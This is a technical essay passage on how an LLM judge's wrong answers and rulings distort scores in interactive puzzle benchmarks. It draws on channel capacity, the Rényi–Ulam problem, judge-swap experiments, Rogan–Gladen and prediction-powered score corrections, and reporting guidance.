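A wrong answer doesn't always make the player fail the puzzle, so these figures are upper limits on the damage. Suppose a player would solve 60% of puzzles with a perfect judge. If a single wrong answer always made the player fail, it would solve 49% with an error rate of 1% and 22% with an error rate of 5%. If wrong answers never mattered, it would solve 60%. The measured score lies between these extremes, and at a 5% error rate the range of 22% to 60% is too wide to be much use.

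Judge errors affect players more when they take more rounds. Kimi-k2 took 12.3 rounds on average to solve a situation puzzle and DeepSeek-v3.2 took 18.0, according to Yue and colleagues. A player that submits in round 12 has relied on 11 answers, and one that submits in round 18 has relied on 17. If the judge gets 5% of answers wrong, the chance that all of them are right is 57% for the first player and 42% for the second.

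### How much information a noisy answer carries

A perfect yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit. If the judge flips each answer with probability $e$, information theory puts the most that an answer can carry, the *capacity* of the channel, at

$$C=1-H(e)=1+e\log_2 e+(1-e)\log_2(1-e)$$

For $e=0.05$ this is $1-0.216-0.070$, or about 0.714 bits.

| Judge error rate | Bits per answer | Bits in 20 answers | Explanations that 20 answers can distinguish |
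|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 20 | about 1 million |
| 0.1% | 0.989 | 19.8 | about 900,000 |
| 1% | 0.919 | 18.4 | about 340,000 |
| 5% | 0.714 | 14.3 | about 20,000 |

An error rate of 5% removes 29% of the information because the player doesn't know which answers are wrong. If the judge instead replied "I can't tell" to a random 5% of questions, the player would lose only one bit of the 20. This is a good reason to give the judge a way to report its own uncertainty, separate from the label for facts that the story leaves open.

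These figures are upper limits that only very long games with cleverly designed questions can approach, so a real game of 20 questions will do worse.

### The Rényi–Ulam problem

In his 1976 autobiography, the mathematician Stanisław Ulam asked how many yes-or-no questions it takes to find a number between one and a million if the person answering may lie once. Alfréd Rényi had studied a similar problem in the 1960s. If the person never lies, 20 questions are enough. One way to guard against a lie is to ask each question twice, and a third time if the answers differ, which takes up to 41 questions.

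The best strategy needs only 25. With $q$ questions and at most one lie, each number can produce $q+1$ different patterns of answers, one with no lie and one for each place where the lie could fall. There are only $2^q$ patterns in all, so the questioner needs

$$N(q+1)\le 2^q$$

to separate $N$ numbers. For a million numbers, 24 questions fall short and 25 are enough. One way to do it is to ask for the 20 binary digits of the number, then use five more questions to ask whether certain groups of those digits contain an odd number of ones. The answers to these five show where the lie was, if there was one.

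By the same formula, 20 questions can distinguish only about 50,000 explanations if one answer may be a lie. A player can apply the idea loosely by asking a question that depends on several earlier answers, such as whether Ah Xing is an adult whom the child took for a pupil. A "yes" supports two earlier answers. But players have little reason to use rounds this way if they have been told the answers will be truthful. The builder could tell them the judge's error rate, but the evaluation would then also test how well they handle unreliable answers.

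### Errors that come in clusters

Real errors are often not independent, because a judge that misreads a story tends to get several questions about it wrong.

Suppose a judge has an error rate of 32% on the tenth of puzzles it misreads and 2% on the rest. Its average is still 5%, but the share of 20-question games with no errors is

$$0.9(0.98)^{20}+0.1(0.68)^{20}\approx 60\%$$

compared with 36% for independent errors. More games escape untouched, while games on the misread puzzles contain more than six wrong answers each, which few players could survive. The puzzles that the judge misreads then act as unsolvable puzzles, and they lower every player's maximum score.

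Errors also tend to fall on borderline questions, which are more common when a player's theory is nearly right. A wrong "no" then does far more harm than a wrong "no" about an irrelevant detail. One error can also make the next more likely, because a misled player may start asking stranger questions that are harder for the judge to answer. An average error rate doesn't show how much harm each error does or whether one error led to another.

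### What happened when the judge changed

The most direct way to test whether the choice of judge affects the scores is to replay the games with a different judge. Yue and colleagues did this for three of their tasks.

On the situation puzzles, four players were each tested with several judges, using the same prompt, temperature and turn budget. The scores changed with the judge, but weaker players "rarely" overtook stronger ones. With only 46 puzzles, chance alone would produce an occasional swap between players with similar scores.

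The webpage scores moved much further:

| Player | Judge: qwen-vl-max | Judge: gemini-2.5-flash | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 58.06 | 42.20 | 15.86 |
| Grok-4.1-fast | 57.22 | 31.28 | 25.94 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 54.50 | 30.84 | 23.66 |
| Qwen3-max | 52.64 | 30.40 | 22.24 |

The order of the players is the same in both columns, which Yue and colleagues take as support for using a single judge. But the gaps between players differ. GPT-5-mini leads Grok-4.1-fast by 0.84 points with the first judge and by 10.92 with the second. The three players behind GPT-5-mini are spread over 4.58 points with the first judge and 0.88 with the second. A reader would see a close race at the top in the first column, but a clear winner and a three-way tie for second place in the other.

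In the table, the gap between the first and last players is 5.42 points with qwen-vl-max as the judge and 11.80 with gemini-2.5-flash. This doesn't support Yue and colleagues' claim that the judges that gave higher scores, which they call stronger, separate the players more clearly.

The benchmark is meant to measure how much players gain from asking questions. In the main run, 20 rounds of questions raised Grok-4.1-fast's score from 53.19 to 57.12, the largest gain of any player. Changing the judge lowered the same player's score by more than six times that amount.

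Yue and colleagues replaced the model in all three jobs at once: writing the opening description, answering questions and scoring the final page. The three effects are easy to separate. If both judges score the same 200 saved pages (four players, 50 screenshots each), any difference in the scores is due to scoring alone. Playing again with the original descriptions and scorer, but a new model answering questions, would isolate the effect of the answers.

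In mathematics, three players faced a range of judges on 52 problems:

| Player | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy | Difference in problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-flash | 59.6% | 69.2% | 5 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 34.6% | 48.1% | 7 |
| Kimi-k2 | 32.7% | 38.5% | 3 |

Gemini-3-flash is well ahead with every judge. The other two are harder to rank, because DeepSeek-v3.2's lowest score is below Kimi-k2's highest. DeepSeek-v3.2's score in the main results is its highest, and with a different judge it would have scored 34.6%, the same as Kimi-k2 in the main run.

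Some of this variation is probably due to chance. If the two DeepSeek-v3.2 results came from independent sets of 52 problems, the difference of 13.5 points would have a margin of error of about 19 points either way. Using the same problems narrows the margin, but picking the highest and lowest of several results exaggerates the difference. The experiment shows that scores can change by this much when the judge changes, but not how much of the change the judge caused.

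It also leaves out the result that most needed checking, Grok-4.1-fast's narrow lead over GPT-5-mini in the run that Grok itself judged, because neither model was among the three players. Both models could play the 52 problems again with a judge from another company, which would take 104 games.

### The same model as player and judge

TurtleSoup-Bench makes the comparison even harder, because each model in its main experiments got its answers from a judge running on the same model. A model's score therefore depends on how well it answers questions as well as how well it asks them, although Zhou and colleagues describe the judge as a "deterministic and truthful interactive environment" and not as something under evaluation.

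Invented scores for two models show how the abilities mix:

| | Judge runs on model A | Judge runs on model B |
|---|---|---|
| Player runs on model A | 50 | 41 |
| Player runs on model B | 42 | 30 |

When each model is tested with itself as the judge, A scores 50 and B scores 30, a gap of 20 points. The gap is only 8 points when A judges both players and 11 when B does, so about half of the 20-point gap comes from the judges. The two published scores aren't enough to separate the effect of the players from that of the judges, which also requires at least one score from a pairing in which one model plays and the other judges.

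The design probably exaggerates differences between strong and weak models, because a weak player also gets weak answers and badly placed "Key Clue" markers. Rerunning the weakest and strongest players with one fixed judge would show roughly how large the exaggeration is.

### Correcting the score for wrong rulings

Wrong rulings on final submissions are easier to deal with, because a builder can estimate how often they happen and adjust the score. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the method in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. Lee and colleagues applied it to graders in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*.

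Let $\theta$ be the share of submissions that are really correct. The judge accepts a share $q_1$ of the correct ones, called its *sensitivity*, and rejects a share $q_0$ of the incorrect ones, its *specificity*. The submissions it accepts are a mixture of correct ones and incorrect ones that slipped through, so the share it accepts is

$$p=\theta q_1+(1-\theta)(1-q_0)$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives the corrected score:

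$$\theta=\frac{p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}$$

Suppose a player makes one submission on each of 400 puzzles and the judge accepts 80 of them, or 20%. People have also labelled 200 other submissions. The judge accepted 95 of the 100 correct ones and rejected 90 of the 100 incorrect ones. The corrected score is

$$\theta=\frac{0.20+0.90-1}{0.90+0.95-1}=\frac{0.10}{0.85}\approx 11.8\%$$

About 47 of the 400 submissions are correct, and the judge would accept 45 of them. It would also accept about 35 of the 353 incorrect ones, for a total of 80 accepted submissions. Almost half of those are false successes, although the judge is right at least 90% of the time on both kinds of submission. This happens because incorrect submissions are so common here that even a modest error rate on them produces many false successes.

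Uncertainty comes from the 400 puzzles and from the labels:

$$\text{standard error}=\frac{1}{q_0+q_1-1}\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}+\frac{(1-\theta)^2q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0}+\frac{\theta^2q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of puzzles, and $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the numbers of incorrect and correct submissions that people labelled. The standard error in the example is 3.9 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of about 4% to 19%. Lee and colleagues recommend an adjustment for small samples, which changes the interval to 3% to 19%. An interval based on the raw score alone would be narrower, at 16% to 24%, but would not include the corrected score.

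Most of the uncertainty from the labels comes from the incorrect submissions. Lee and colleagues show that the best split is roughly

$$\frac{m_0}{m_1}\approx\left(\frac{1}{p}-1\right)\sqrt{\frac{1-q_0}{1-q_1}}$$

In the example this ratio is about 5.7, so a builder with 200 labels should use about 170 on incorrect submissions and 30 on correct ones. That would reduce the margin from 7.7 to 6.7 points. This split is also convenient because correct submissions to hard puzzles are scarce.

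The formula can give weak players negative scores. If this judge accepted 2 of 46 submissions, the corrected score would be about −7%, which Lee and colleagues would set to zero.

For a set of 46 puzzles, the correction is hardly worth using, because a person can read all 46 final submissions in an afternoon and fix any wrong rulings by the judge. The correction is more useful for hundreds or thousands of games, or for automated runs that a builder repeats every week.

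If players may submit several times, the judge's specificity is lower for whole games than for single rulings. The builder should therefore apply the formula to whole games and label whether each game ended in a correct submission.

### Choosing between corrections

A newer method, *prediction-powered inference*, starts with the judge's score and subtracts the judge's average error on a sample that people have labelled. If the judge accepts 20% of all submissions, and in a random sample of 200 it accepted 40 while people accepted 24, the corrected score is $20\%-(20\%-12\%)=12\%$.

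In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that this method has a smaller variance in large samples than Rogan and Gladen's formula. With the error rates from the example and 200 randomly chosen labels, the margin would be about 5.7 points instead of 6.6.

The advantage depends on the sample being random. Lee and colleagues point out that prediction-powered inference becomes biased if correct submissions are more common in the labelled sample than in the real games. A builder who writes extra correct submissions by hand because the players produced too few creates this problem. Rogan and Gladen's formula still works as long as the judge treats the handwritten submissions like real ones. The judge may not do so, since a puzzle's author tends to write clearer explanations than a player.

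Comparing players is riskier than scoring one, because the judge may be more lenient with some players than others. If it is, correcting every player's score with the same measured sensitivity and specificity slightly widens the false gap between them. Suppose two players both get 20% of submissions right. The judge accepts 95% of each player's correct submissions, but it accepts 5% of the first player's wrong submissions and 10% of the second's. The raw scores are 23% and 27%. Correcting both with the first player's rates gives 20% and 24.4%, so the false gap grows from 4 points to 4.4.

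With a poor judge, the gap can grow enormously, because the formula divides by $q_0+q_1-1$. This number, called *Youden's J*, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that can't tell correct from incorrect. In the biology test by Fiedler, J for the grader Mistral Large was 0.09 on Gemma 3's answers and 0.38 on Qwen 2.5's. Gemma 3 was really 4.8 points more accurate:

| Method | Gemma 3 minus Qwen 2.5 | 95% interval |
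|---|---|---|
| Truth | +4.8 points | |
| Raw scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, same rates for both | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference, separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction made a wrong answer much worse and gave it an interval that looks conclusive. Using separate rates avoided the false certainty but left an interval too wide to use. Only prediction-powered inference, in a version tuned to reduce variance, got the direction of the difference right, and it tripled the size of the difference.

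A judge with a reference explanation should do far better than this. In the worked example J is 0.85, so dividing by it magnifies errors only slightly. Fiedler's mathematics test is the more relevant warning. J ranged from 0.40 to 0.67 there and didn't clearly differ between the two models, yet the shared correction still produced a difference of 6 to 9 points when the true difference was 0.3. The only safe way to compare players with close scores is to label some submissions from every player.

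### Why no formula repairs a misdirected game

These corrections all estimate how many submissions were correct in the games as played. If the judge gives a wrong answer during play and it leads the player to a wrong explanation, the judge is right to reject that explanation, so the ruling contains no error to correct.

Suppose a player would solve 40% of puzzles with a perfect judge, but the judge's wrong answers during play lower its score by 8 percentage points. Even a perfect correction of the rulings would still give 32%. Accidental hints from the judge raise the score, and the correction doesn't remove that error either.

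Throwing out every game in which the judge gave a wrong answer doesn't solve the problem. Long games contain more errors, so the remaining games would be mostly short ones on easy puzzles.

A better method is to replay a sample of games in which people found a wrong answer from the judge. The builder rewinds each game to the wrong answer, corrects it, and lets the tested model continue. Since any second attempt might succeed by luck, the builder should also replay the same games from the same point with the wrong answer left in. The difference between the two solve rates estimates how much the errors lowered the solve rate in these games.

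Another approach is to flip an extra 5% of the judge's answers at random and compare the solve rates with and without the flips. If the rate falls from 30% to 25%, each percentage point of error lowers the score by about one point, and a judge with an error rate of 2% has probably lowered the player's score by about two points. This method needs no human labels, but it will probably underestimate the damage, because random flips often produce absurd answers that a player may notice, while a judge's own mistakes are usually plausible.

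### What official guidance covers

In January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for comments on a draft, NIST AI 800-2, which covers choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presents the draft's practices as preliminary and voluntary.

In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of nine countries and the European Union, published a more specific guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It tells evaluators to check a language model judge against human judgements on a representative sample, to consider using several judges, and to keep the judge's logs as well as the tested model's. They should also record the model version, the provider, the code version, the prompts and the settings.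 The provider matters because two companies can serve the same model with different capabilities.

The guide lets evaluators adapt prompts to each model if they want its best performance, but says the scoring "should always be comparable", with the same criteria and graders for every model. A judge that answers questions is involved in both prompting and scoring, because its answers shape the output that it later scores. The sensible reading is that the stricter rule for scoring applies to it, which would exclude giving each tested model a judge that runs on that same model.

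The guide also warns against adjusting prompts on the items that produce the final score, and suggests setting aside 20–30% of items for the final test. With 46 puzzles, that would leave only 9 to 14 for the final test. A builder with so few puzzles should develop the judge's prompt on other puzzles and keep all 46 for the final test.

None of this was written for judges that host puzzles. The checklist in *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) includes whether the judge evaluates other models' outputs or annotates text. A judge that tells a player whether Ah Xing is a pupil does neither, so builders have to add items on the answers given during play.

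### What to publish

| Publish | What a reader can do with it |
|---|---|
| The judge's exact model version, provider, settings and dates of use | Tell whether a later run used the same judge |
| The full prompt, with the definition of each label | Predict how the judge should treat unclear questions |
| Transcripts, including the judge's replies before any filtering | Recheck answers and look for hints |
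| A table of the judge's answers against human labels, for each player | See which errors are common and whether they fall equally |
| Sensitivity and specificity of the rulings, for each player | Correct the scores or reject a correction |
| Scores from games with a second judge | See how far the result depends on the first |

The score should have an interval, and Fiedler recommends saying whether that interval reflects the choice of test items, the labelled sample, repeated runs of the judge or some combination. For example, Gemini-3-flash solved 14 of the 46 puzzles, which gives a 95% interval of 19% to 45%. GPT-5-mini solved eight, which gives 9% to 31%. Both intervals allow only for the small number of puzzles, and allowing for the judge's errors as well would widen them.

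To get results with a second judge, the builder should run new games rather than have it rule on old submissions. The second judge should come from a different company, ideally one whose model is not among the leading players. When two judges disagree as much as they did on the webpages, averaging their scores would hide the disagreement, so the builder should report both judges' scores separately.

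A builder should also plan for the judge model being withdrawn. The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), a US civil rights group, tested how language models recommend homes and found that losing a judge model this way could break the evaluation. NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) asks for documented procedures for replacing a judge. For a puzzle judge, the builder can test any replacement on the labelled questions. A few earlier players should then repeat their games with the new judge, because otherwise scores from before and after the change can't be compared. A judge with downloadable weights avoids most of these problems, since nobody can withdraw or quietly alter a saved copy.

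Publishing every transcript reveals the hidden truths, and future models may train on them and solve the puzzles from memory. One compromise is to publish the complete games for perhaps a third of the puzzles and give independent reviewers private access to the rest. The published third should be a random sample, so that readers can use it to estimate the judge's error rate for the whole set.
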